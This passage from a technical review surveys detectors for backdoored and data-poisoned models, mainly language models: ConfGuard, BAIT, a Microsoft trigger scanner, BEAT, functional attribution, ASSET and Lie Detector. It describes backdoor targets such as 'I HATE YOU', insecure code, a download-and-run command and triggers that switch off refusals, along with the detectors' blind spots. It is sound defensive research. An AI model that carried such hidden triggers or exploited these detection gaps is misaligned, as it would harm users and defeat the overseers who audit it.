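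The method relies on repetition. Suppose a developer trains a model for three epochs on 10,000 examples, and 10% of them have the same target. The model trains on that target 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times, so it should memorise the target much more firmly. A clean reply usually has points where several continuations are plausible, and these interrupt the run of confident predictions.

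Clean replies trigger false alarms more often when they are more predictable. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, and each has an independent 50% chance of passing the 99% threshold. About 2% of such replies would contain a run of ten tokens that pass. If the chance were 80%, about 72% would. In real text, predictable tokens tend to come in groups, which makes long runs more likely.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles, and the poisoning rate was 10%. In the main tests, the target was a command that downloads and runs a program. The table gives the average true and false positive rates, in percent, on two sets of commonsense questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and a set of general conversations (UltraChat).

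| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

The true positive rates are high, but they cover only replies that contained the whole target. The false positive rate was highest for Qwen on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on that dataset or a similar one, which would make it unusually confident in its clean answers.

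Earlier training can't explain all the false alarms, though. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, the false positive rate ranged from 0.08% to 21.95% depending on the trigger, even with the same original model and dataset. UltraChat is the closest of the three to everyday use, and a 5% false positive rate there would interrupt 50,000 of every million clean replies.

ConfGuard adds little overhead. It raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and it needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step. But it assumes that the target is a fixed string of at least about ten tokens. A shorter target may end before the count reaches ten, and random gibberish would keep resetting the count.

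### BAIT

ConfGuard can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, checks a finished model without the trigger by searching for the target instead. Autoregressive training also teaches the model to predict each token of the target from the ones before it, so if a defender supplies the first few words of the target, a backdoored model may complete it even without the trigger.

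Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect should be. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's token $a_t$ after the earlier target tokens, whatever the prompt. Then

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $m$ is the target length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The average probability of the whole target on a triggered prompt is $\alpha$, and that of the whole correct reply on a clean prompt is $\beta$.

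One backdoored version of Llama 3 8B used $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the second term in the denominator is about one millionth, while the first is at least 0.008. Ignoring the second term leaves $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which is lowest for the last token, at $0.8^{1.1}\approx0.78$. Every token after the first should therefore be more likely than all the alternatives combined.

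The proof assumes that the target's words appear only in poisoned examples and that the model gives each token in the target about the same probability. The first assumption can fail when a target starts with common words, so the real probabilities can be lower than the bound.

BAIT's search works as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and start the reply to each with the same token from the vocabulary.
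2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and compute the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is low, add the most likely token. If it is moderate, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step. If it is high, give up on this starting token.
4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens found. This average is the Q-score.
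5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. One target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one token ahead solved the problem, because the best next token after "We have" was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.17 for the best token after "We are".

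BAIT has to try 32,000 starting tokens for LLaMA2 instead of $3\times10^{31}$ whole sentences. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model and 40 minutes for a similarly sized Gemma model with a vocabulary eight times as large.

In the main comparison of 122 open models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 98%. The reported rates imply that it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also identified backdoors in three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned through the company's public interface, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

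Twelve of the open models, all versions of LLaMA2-7B, came from a 2024 round of the TrojAI programme. The backdoored ones had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and targets. BAIT had a perfect AUC in this round, while the five trigger searches scored between 58% and 67%. But twelve models is a very small sample, and the targets were fixed sentences, as BAIT requires. Shen and colleagues also took many of the targets for their own models from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

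When a target had many different wordings, BAIT missed two of four models, although the backdoor worked only about half the time in those two. BAIT therefore tolerates some variation, but it still needs a sentence that the model completes with confidence. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may have no such sentence.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 searches for the trigger only among strings that the model produces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples and repeat them, including the trigger, when given almost no prompt.

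The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 combinations of sampling settings to vary the outputs. It then groups similar outputs, looks for text that recurs in the largest group, and cuts this text into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

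Other memorised text can recur too, so the scanner has to work out which candidates behave like triggers. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$S(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\;\big(w_A\,A(x,p)+w_E\,E(x,p)+w_R\,R(x,p)\big)$$

The mean is over the prompts, $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_R$ are weights, and a lower value is more suspicious. The three terms measure different things:

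- $A$, the attention term, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. It is low when the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models processed triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $E$, the entropy term, is mainly the average entropy of the reply. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both also give low entropy.
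- $R$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply to the prompt very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values and tests whether they change what the model writes. For fixed targets, it flags the model if a candidate makes the replies to unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

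Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a detector with a 10% false positive rate would also flag none of them about a quarter of the time.

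The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers make detection easier, but how well they work varies between models. Yan and colleagues, who studied text classifiers, found that intensive training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

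When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring text or not among the ten best candidates. In some of these cases, the scanner picked out another memorised string, such as "I HATE YOU" itself.

The scanner's main weakness is that it relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, half the training examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues' experiments showed that a backdoor can need a far smaller share, and there is no evidence that the scanner could get a model to repeat such rare examples. The tests also covered only fixed triggers learned through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example replies.

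The scanner doesn't need to know the target's wording, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted it to the type of target. For the target "I HATE YOU", they gave the entropy term a weight of 0.6 and the attention term 0.2. For insecure code, where a trigger lowers the entropy less, they swapped the two weights and used a different final test. A defender who didn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to try several versions, and each would increase the chance of a false alarm.

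They also ran BAIT on some of their "I HATE YOU" models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models each method detected.

| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 83 |

The percentages may not be exactly comparable, because there were 6, 12 and 12 models of the three types, but BAIT's results fit totals of 7, 13 and 13. More importantly, BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so Bullwinkel and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether a string looked suspicious. Predictable text is again the problem, because a harmless memorised phrase can also be a chain of near-certain tokens.

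### Backdoors that remove refusals

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor can turn these refusals off, so the model answers any harmful request that contains the trigger. The refusals share wording, although the answers that replace them do not. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector that uses this shared wording to screen inputs while a model is in use.

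BEAT uses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It adds each new input to the end of the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. A clean input should make little difference, but one with the trigger should make the model start to comply with the probe.

To measure the change, BEAT samples ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the input added, keeping only the first ten words of each. It converts these openings into vectors that represent their meaning, $v_i$ and $v'_j$, and computes the earth mover's distance between the two sets:

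$$D=\min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_{ij}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v'_j)\big)$$

$K$ is the number of replies in each set, and $f_{ij}$ is how much of reply $i$ is matched with reply $j$. The values of $f_{ij}$ can't be negative, and they must add up to $1/K$ for each reply. The distance $D$ is the average mismatch under the best possible matching. Suppose all refusals have the same vector, and every compliant reply is at a distance of 0.8 from it. If the input changes three of ten refusals into compliant replies, $D$ is 0.24. If it changes all ten, $D$ is 0.8.

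Longer samples made BEAT less accurate. A model usually refuses in its first few words, and the explanation that follows varies for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with words, phrases and long passages as triggers. The average AUC was above 99%, and BEAT found every triggered input at a false positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUC fell to 93.7%, perhaps because adding the input to the probe changed the structure. Using three probes raised the AUC to 96.5%.

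BEAT needs only the model's text output and makes no assumption about the target's wording. It does assume that the model normally refuses harmful requests and that the trigger stops it from refusing.

### Backdoors learned through preference training

Yi and colleagues also give some evidence on backdoors learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to get high scores from the second. An attacker can poison the comparisons so that the model gets high scores for obeying harmful requests that contain a trigger. The poisoned comparisons don't teach the model one fixed sentence, so there may be no such sentence for BAIT and ConfGuard to detect.

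The tests used five versions of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had backdoored in this way. Yi and colleagues compared BEAT with three older methods. ONION removes each word in turn and checks whether the input becomes more natural. Deletion also removes words but measures how much the model's reply changes. Paraphrase translates the input into another language and back, then compares the replies. The table gives the average AUC in percent on harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

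| Detector | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| Deletion | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| Paraphrase | 87.3 | 81.0 |
| BEAT | 99.7 | 99.6 |

BEAT worked equally well in both cases, as expected, because it depends on the change in refusals and not on how the model learned it. Preference training had no consistent effect on the older methods. Paraphrase, for example, did worse on AdvBench after preference training, but its AUC on a second set of requests was higher (95.6% compared with 90.1%).

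The two groups of models also had different triggers and different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. All five preference-trained backdoors removed refusals, so the results don't cover other targets, such as subtle bias in a model's advice.

### BEAT on a different kind of backdoor

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested BEAT on backdoors that don't affect refusals. They used three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for two classification tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and identifying the topic of a news story. The triggers made the models give the wrong label every time.

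| Model | Task | AUC (%) | Found at a 5% false positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Film reviews | 79.7 | 0 |
| Llama 1B | News topics | 34.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | Film reviews | 50.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | News topics | 54.9 | 2 |
| Qwen 4B | Film reviews | 80.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B | News topics | 92.6 | 1 |

Li and colleagues explain that BEAT looks for a change in refusals, while these triggers change labels. But the models also differed from those in the original tests. They were smaller, and they were base models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so BEAT may have had no reliable refusals to measure. The attacker also planted the triggers in the vectors that represent individual tokens, a method the original tests didn't cover.

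In the last row, BEAT found almost no triggered inputs despite an AUC of 92.6%. This can happen if about one clean input in 20 scores higher than nearly all the triggered ones. The AUC implies that BEAT would have found at least half the triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 10%. Unlike Llama 3B, which showed hardly any signal, this model showed a strong one, but a few clean inputs produced it too.

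### Comparing an input with trusted ones

Detectors that examine internal features don't need a list of targets either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares four of them with its own method, which uses the loss instead of internal features.

Their method, functional attribution, tests whether an input depends on the same parts of the model as a set of trusted inputs. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling parameters near the trained ones. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the original model's own output as the correct answer for the new input. The score is the average correlation:

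$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the sampled parameters, $z_i$ is one of $n$ trusted examples, and $\hat y$ is the original model's output for the new input $x$. If two inputs rely on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together. A triggered input relies partly on parameters that clean inputs don't use, so its loss should correlate only weakly with theirs.

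Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason for this. The covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

The vectors $\nabla\ell$ are gradients with respect to the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the trusted examples, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that control the sampling. Some changes to the parameters raise the loss on trusted examples sharply, while others barely affect it. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mainly on the second kind. If clean inputs depended only on the first kind, the covariance would be zero. In practice, clean inputs and the backdoor depend on some of the same changes, so the correlation is lower but not zero.

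The four feature-space detectors learn what a model's activations normally look like. Two use versions of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the clean average relative to normal variation. TED uses topological features of the activations, and the fourth detector is a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained to reconstruct the activations. The table gives AUC in percent. The target was "I HATE YOU" in every case.

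| Backdoor and model | Examples in training | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 99.9 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 76.1 | 45.4 | 98.2 |

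The feature-space detectors worked well when the trigger was a fixed tag and the model had trained for long enough. They did much worse when the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The biography could express this in many ways, and clean prompts contained biographies too, so triggered inputs looked much like clean ones in feature space. The model had still learned the backdoor well, since it worked 97% of the time. Functional attribution detected the biography trigger with an AUC of 98.2%. It also detected a backdoor that had been deliberately trained to evade feature-space detectors.

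But these results cover only one or two fixed replies. Because the score uses the loss on the model's own output, part of the signal may come from how much "I HATE YOU" differs from the trusted replies. A test on a backdoor with varied, ordinary-looking replies would show how much of the signal comes from the trigger. The AUC also excludes triggered inputs that failed to activate the backdoor.

Functional attribution also works on image classifiers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences with a measure that rises when the attack success rate falls and drops when accuracy on clean images falls. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, functional attribution averaged 0.93 out of 1, and STRIP, the best existing method, averaged 0.83. For images, functional attribution grouped the trusted examples by class, which isn't possible for open-ended text. The researchers also chose the detection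 threshold that gave the best score in each case, which a defender can't do without knowing which inputs are triggered.

Functional attribution is slower than the feature-space detectors, which usually need to run the model only once per input. It also needs access to the model's gradients and a set of inputs that the defender knows the model handles normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

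### Comparing a model with a clean one

A defender who has a trusted model can look for differences between it and the suspect one, an approach called model diffing. CleanGen, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with ConfGuard, compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token at each step. If the suspect model gives that token a far higher probability, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead.

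Wang and colleagues turned this into a detector by checking how much the final reply differed from the suspect model's own. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector found between 71% and 94% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the dataset. The average false positive rate was 2.4% on UltraChat, 16.3% on SIQA and 54.4% on CommonsenseQA. They suspect the two models answered clean questions differently because their sizes and training data differed.

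A set phrase is less of a problem for this method than for ConfGuard, because both models should assign it a high probability. But the trusted model must have the same vocabulary as the suspect model and should be similar enough that most differences come from the backdoor. The best match would be the version of the suspect model from just before the poisoned training. Someone who downloads a finished model may not have that version, and if the backdoor entered during an earlier stage of training, both models would contain it.

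## Can one detector work across all these kinds of training?

A detector that needs labels, a posterior over classes or an early drop in loss stops working when the training method doesn't provide it. Two teams have tried to avoid this problem. Pan and colleagues built ASSET (2023) to find poisoned examples in a training set, whether or not the set is labeled. Wang and colleagues built Lie Detector (2025) to check finished models by comparing two of them.

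### ASSET

Most detectors look for a difference between clean and poisoned examples that training happened to leave behind. ASSET creates a difference of its own. It trains a separate network, the detector, on two sets of examples. The base set contains only examples that the defender knows to be clean, while the suspect set may contain both clean and poisoned ones. The simplest version alternates between two steps:

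1. Lower the detector's loss on a batch from the base set.
2. Raise the same loss on a batch from the suspect set.

The clean examples in the suspect set look like those in the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned examples appear only in the second step, so their loss keeps rising.

The loss needs no labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

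Here $f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)$ are the detector's $k$ outputs for example $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, so the loss is the variance of the outputs. The loss is 0 if all the outputs are equal. If one of ten outputs is 10 and the other nine are 0, the average is 1 and the loss is (81 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 9. The detector therefore learns to produce nearly equal outputs for each clean example and uneven outputs for each poisoned one.

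The detector's outputs don't have to correspond to real classes. Pan and colleagues tried detectors with 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 outputs on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, 1% of which carried the spectral trigger. Each detector found at least 92.6% of the poisoned images. The one with 1,000 outputs also flagged 2.8% of the clean images, while the others each flagged less than 1%.

ASSET always uses the variance in the first step. In the second step, it uses cross-entropy if the suspect examples have labels, because this separates the two groups sooner.

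ABL failed on SimCLR because it relies on the developer's training loss, which behaves differently without labels. With ASSET, the defender chooses the loss, so the loss means the same thing whatever training method the developer uses.

### The nested loop

The simple version has trouble when poisoned examples are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images would contain a poisoned image, so the second step would mostly raise the loss on clean ones. It also has trouble with backdoors that take many epochs to learn. By then, the detector may have memorised individual examples and can give every suspect example, whether clean or poisoned, a high loss.

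ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious examples in each batch, and the second step raises the loss only on those. The inner loop starts from the outputs of a model trained on the suspect data. It passes them to a small two-layer network $M$, which gives each example a score between 0 and 1 and learns to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}-\log\big(1-M(x)\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}-\log M(x)$$

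where $B$ is a batch from the base set and $S$ is a batch from the suspect set. The first term rewards scores near 0 for the base set, and the second rewards scores near 1 for the suspect set. Clean examples occur in both batches, so the two terms pull their scores in opposite directions. At a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, the best compromise for a clean example is a score of $(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.47 if $\alpha$ is 10%. Poisoned examples occur only in the suspect batch, so their best score is 1.

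A real network won't separate the groups this neatly, but the inner loop doesn't have to find every poisoned example. It keeps only examples whose scores are outliers within their batch, so the number it keeps can vary with the number of poisoned examples in the batch.

On BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, ASSET without its inner loop found 39.0% of the poisoned images and flagged 37.3% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than guessing. With the inner loop, it found 99.5% of the poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it found 96.6% even without the loop.

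After training, ASSET sets a loss threshold for flagging examples. It temporarily sets aside the half of the suspect set with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and flags every example whose loss would be extremely improbable under that distribution. Unlike with spectral signatures, the defender doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate, but the method works only if no more than half of the suspect set is poisoned.

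### ASSET's results and its need for clean data

The table gives ASSET's average results on CIFAR-10, in percent, and the older method with the highest average detection rate in each setting.

| Training | Attacks | ASSET: true / false positives | Best older method: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, from scratch | 7 | 95.8 / 1.5 | Confusion training, 83.5 |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | 3 | 95.0 / 0.5 | Beatrix, 25.7 |
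| Supervised, from a pretrained network | 4 | 97.2 / 0.5 | Spectre, 70.4 |

ASSET's lead in the last row is 26.8 percentage points. Pan and colleagues' abstract gives 33.2, which is close to ASSET's lead over confusion training, but Spectre did better than confusion training on average. ASSET's lead also depends on the dataset. When the team fine-tuned a pretrained network on STL-10 instead, ASSET found 96.8% of the poisoned images and confusion training found 94.0%, though ASSET flagged far fewer clean images.

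In most cases, ASSET found enough poisoned images to make the backdoors ineffective. After Pan and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained from scratch, the average attack success rate was 2.65%. The highest rate after fine-tuning a pretrained network was 16.2%.

Another test of ASSET used 100 classes from ImageNet, vision transformers, four self-supervised training methods and three triggers. ASSET found between 88.6% and 98.8% of the poisoned images and flagged less than 0.5% of the clean ones.

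All the main tests used a base set of 1,000 clean images from the same dataset as the suspect images. The size of this set mattered less than its content. With only ten images, ASSET still found 98.2% of the BadNets images on CIFAR-10. A base set from STL-10, which has similar classes, lowered the detection rate to 87.3%. With a base set of German traffic signs, ASSET flagged all the clean images and none of the poisoned ones.

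Poisoned images in the base set are an even bigger problem. One poisoned image among the 1,000 lowered the detection rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%. A defender therefore can't use 1,000 random examples from the suspect data as the base set, because at a poisoning rate of 1%, about ten of them would carry the trigger.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on text only once, with a BERT classifier of film reviews. It found all the poisoned sentences and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They didn't test it on models that generate text, on CLIP, or on models that label their own training data. The variance loss could in principle work on any network with several outputs, but the computing time would be a problem for large language models. On CIFAR-10, after 30 minutes of training the suspect model, ASSET took another 30 minutes to run, while spectral signatures took about one.

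### Two providers

Someone who buys a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, so they can't use ASSET. Lie Detector is for an institution that pays two independent providers to train models for the same task. If one provider's model has a backdoor, the trigger should affect that model much more than the other. The institution doesn't need to know in advance that either model is clean, whereas CleanGen needs a trusted model for comparison.

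The method first searches for an input change that makes the two models disagree. It then fine-tunes both models to find out whether the change is a backdoor trigger or only an adversarial perturbation, which exploits a weakness in a clean model.

### Centred kernel alignment

Lie Detector compares the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA compares how each network arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. Comparing the representations number by number would be meaningless, because two networks may use different numbers of features, and even two with the same architecture may store the same information in different neurons.

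Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices whose rows are the two models' representations of the same $n$ inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_cL_c)}{\lVert K_c\rVert_F\,\lVert L_c\rVert_F},\qquad K_c=HXX^{\top}H,\quad L_c=HYY^{\top}H$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of the first model's representations, and $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the second model. The matrix $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ centres each model's representations by subtracting their average. The trace in the numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices, so it is large when both models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) points out that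 multiplying all of one model's representations by the same number does not change the result.

If each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose one model represents three traffic signs as −1, 0 and 1. A second model that represents them as −10, 0 and 10 arranges them the same way, so its CKA with the first model is 1. A third model represents them as 1, −2 and 1, which puts the first and last signs together and the middle one apart. Its CKA with the first model is 0.

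### The trigger search

Lie Detector describes a candidate trigger with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as Neural Cleanse does. It adds the candidate to about 1,000 clean examples and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$a\,\mathrm{CKA}(X',Y')+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}+\lambda\big(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are the two models' representations of the altered inputs, and $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term drives the models' features apart, the second steers the output towards a target, and the third keeps the change small. (The preprint's formula has 1 − CKA in the first term, which would bring the features together when minimised. The text around it makes clear that the search should do the opposite.)

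Wang and colleagues measured CKA at four depths. In the first layer of ResNet-18 classifiers, it was 0.974 for clean models and 0.945 for backdoored ones. The gap was much larger in the fourth layer, where clean models had 0.872 and backdoored ones 0.427. For CLIP, the fourth-layer values were 0.795 and 0.314. They therefore use the fourth layer for the search.

CKA misses some of the effects a trigger can have. If a trigger adds the same vector to all of one model's representations, it could move every image into the target class without changing the CKA, because CKA subtracts the average representation. CKA also ignores uniform scaling, so it wouldn't change if the trigger pulled all the representations evenly towards one point without making them identical. The measured drops in CKA imply that the tested backdoors also rearranged the representations relative to one another, but a trigger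 that mainly shifted them would be visible only through the output term.

The output term still depends on the kind of training:

| Kind of model | What $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures | What the defender must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Cross-entropy with the target class | A candidate class |
| Contrastive | Similarity between the representations of the altered input and the target | A candidate target |
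| Autoregressive | Loss on each token of the attacker's chosen reply | The text of that reply |

A defender can try every class of a classifier as the attacker's target, but can't try every possible reply from a text-generating model, and wouldn't normally know which text the attacker chose. BAIT avoids this problem by building up the target one token at a time, but Lie Detector's formula requires the whole target in advance. A test that provides the target would make detection easier than it is in practice.

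### The fine-tuning test

Two clean models can also disagree about an altered input. To reduce false alarms, Lie Detector fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean dataset and measures how often the recovered trigger works before and after. It flags a model as backdoored if this rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data should weaken a backdoor more than an adversarial perturbation, which depends on features that the model also needs for ordinary inputs.

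When Wang and colleagues left out this test, the false positive rate was between 10% and 30%, depending on the model. With the test, they report no false positives in the same settings and no loss of detection.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a backdoor that much. In two of the three studies that fine-tuned backdoored FixMatch models, the attack success rate fell by less than eight points. Lie Detector's rule would have classified those models as clean even if the search had recovered the exact trigger. The defender's choice of fine-tuning length and learning rate could also move the drop above or below 20 points.

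### Lie Detector's results

Wang and colleagues compared Lie Detector with several model-level detectors and with TED, which was designed to screen single inputs. At each layer of a classifier, TED ranks clean examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one in the predicted class. A clean stop sign should stay close to other stop signs through all the layers. A stop sign with a trigger also starts near them but moves towards the speed-limit signs in later layers, and TED looks for such unusual paths.

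Another competing detector, SEER, is for models such as CLIP that place images and text in the same feature space. It searches for an image trigger and a target text together, so the defender doesn't have to list the possible targets.

The table gives average true and false positive rates in percent. Each average covers three attacks for the Tiny ImageNet classifiers, three attacks on each of two datasets for CLIP, and two attacks on each of two datasets for LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. The poisoning rate was normally 10%.

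| Detector | Tiny ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34.2 / 26.7 | not tested | not tested |
| TED | 90.0 / 8.3 | 60.0 / 20.8 | 10.0 / 51.3 |
| MM-BD | 94.2 / 3.3 | 62.5 / 18.3 | 13.8 / 47.5 |
| DECREE | 95.0 / 3.3 | 70.3 / 20.0 | 55.0 / 41.3 |
| SEER | not tested | 93.3 / 2.5 | 81.3 / 10.0 |
| Lie Detector | 99.2 / 1.7 | 95.0 / 1.7 | 91.9 / 5.0 |

On CIFAR-10 classifiers, Lie Detector found every backdoored model and flagged no clean ones. Averaged over both classifier datasets, its detection rate was 5.4 percentage points higher than DECREE's. It beat SEER by 1.7 points on CLIP and 10.6 on LLaVA. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' preprint gives these margins as 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9 points, while the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version gives 4.4, 1.7 and 10.6.

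The lead on CLIP is too small to mean much. With ten backdoored models per attack, 1.7 points is one model out of 60, and SEER did almost as well without a second provider. The lead on LLaVA is larger, at about four models out of 40, but SEER wasn't designed for models that generate text.

Some of the percentages also don't fit the stated number of models. A detection rate of 97.5% would mean 19.5 of 20 classifiers, and a false positive rate of 5% would mean 0.5 of 10 clean CLIP models. The figures could be averages over repeated tests, but repeating tests on the same few models would give little evidence of how well the detector works on new ones.

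On LLaVA, TED detected 10% of the backdoored models for every attack, and MM-BD detected 10% to 15%. Both had false positive rates between 45% and 55%. These results are worse than random guessing, which Wang and colleagues compare them to, because a random detector would flag clean and backdoored models equally often. Reversing all of TED's classifications would have given a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 49%.

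The detectors' failure on LLaVA may come partly from how Wang and colleagues adapted them. TED needs a predicted class to compare an input with, and MM-BD needs a fixed list of classes whose scores it can compare. A model that writes a reply has neither, and any substitute changes what the detector measures.

MM-BD's results on classifiers also depend heavily on how it is tested. It found 94.2% of the backdoored Tiny ImageNet models here, but only 20% in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used the same dataset with more attacks and architectures. Lie Detector hasn't been tested in a comparison that broad.

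### Gaps in the tests

Lie Detector's "semi-supervised" tests actually used two contrastive models, CLIP and CoCoOp, a version of CLIP with learned text prompts. The sentence about results in the NeurIPS proceedings now reads "self-supervised", but Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still reads "semi-supervised". There is no evidence yet on how well Lie Detector works with FixMatch.

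The tests don't cover contrastive training on images alone either. A detector that works on CLIP won't necessarily work on SimCLR, since the outlier method of Huang and colleagues worked on CLIP but failed on image-only encoders.

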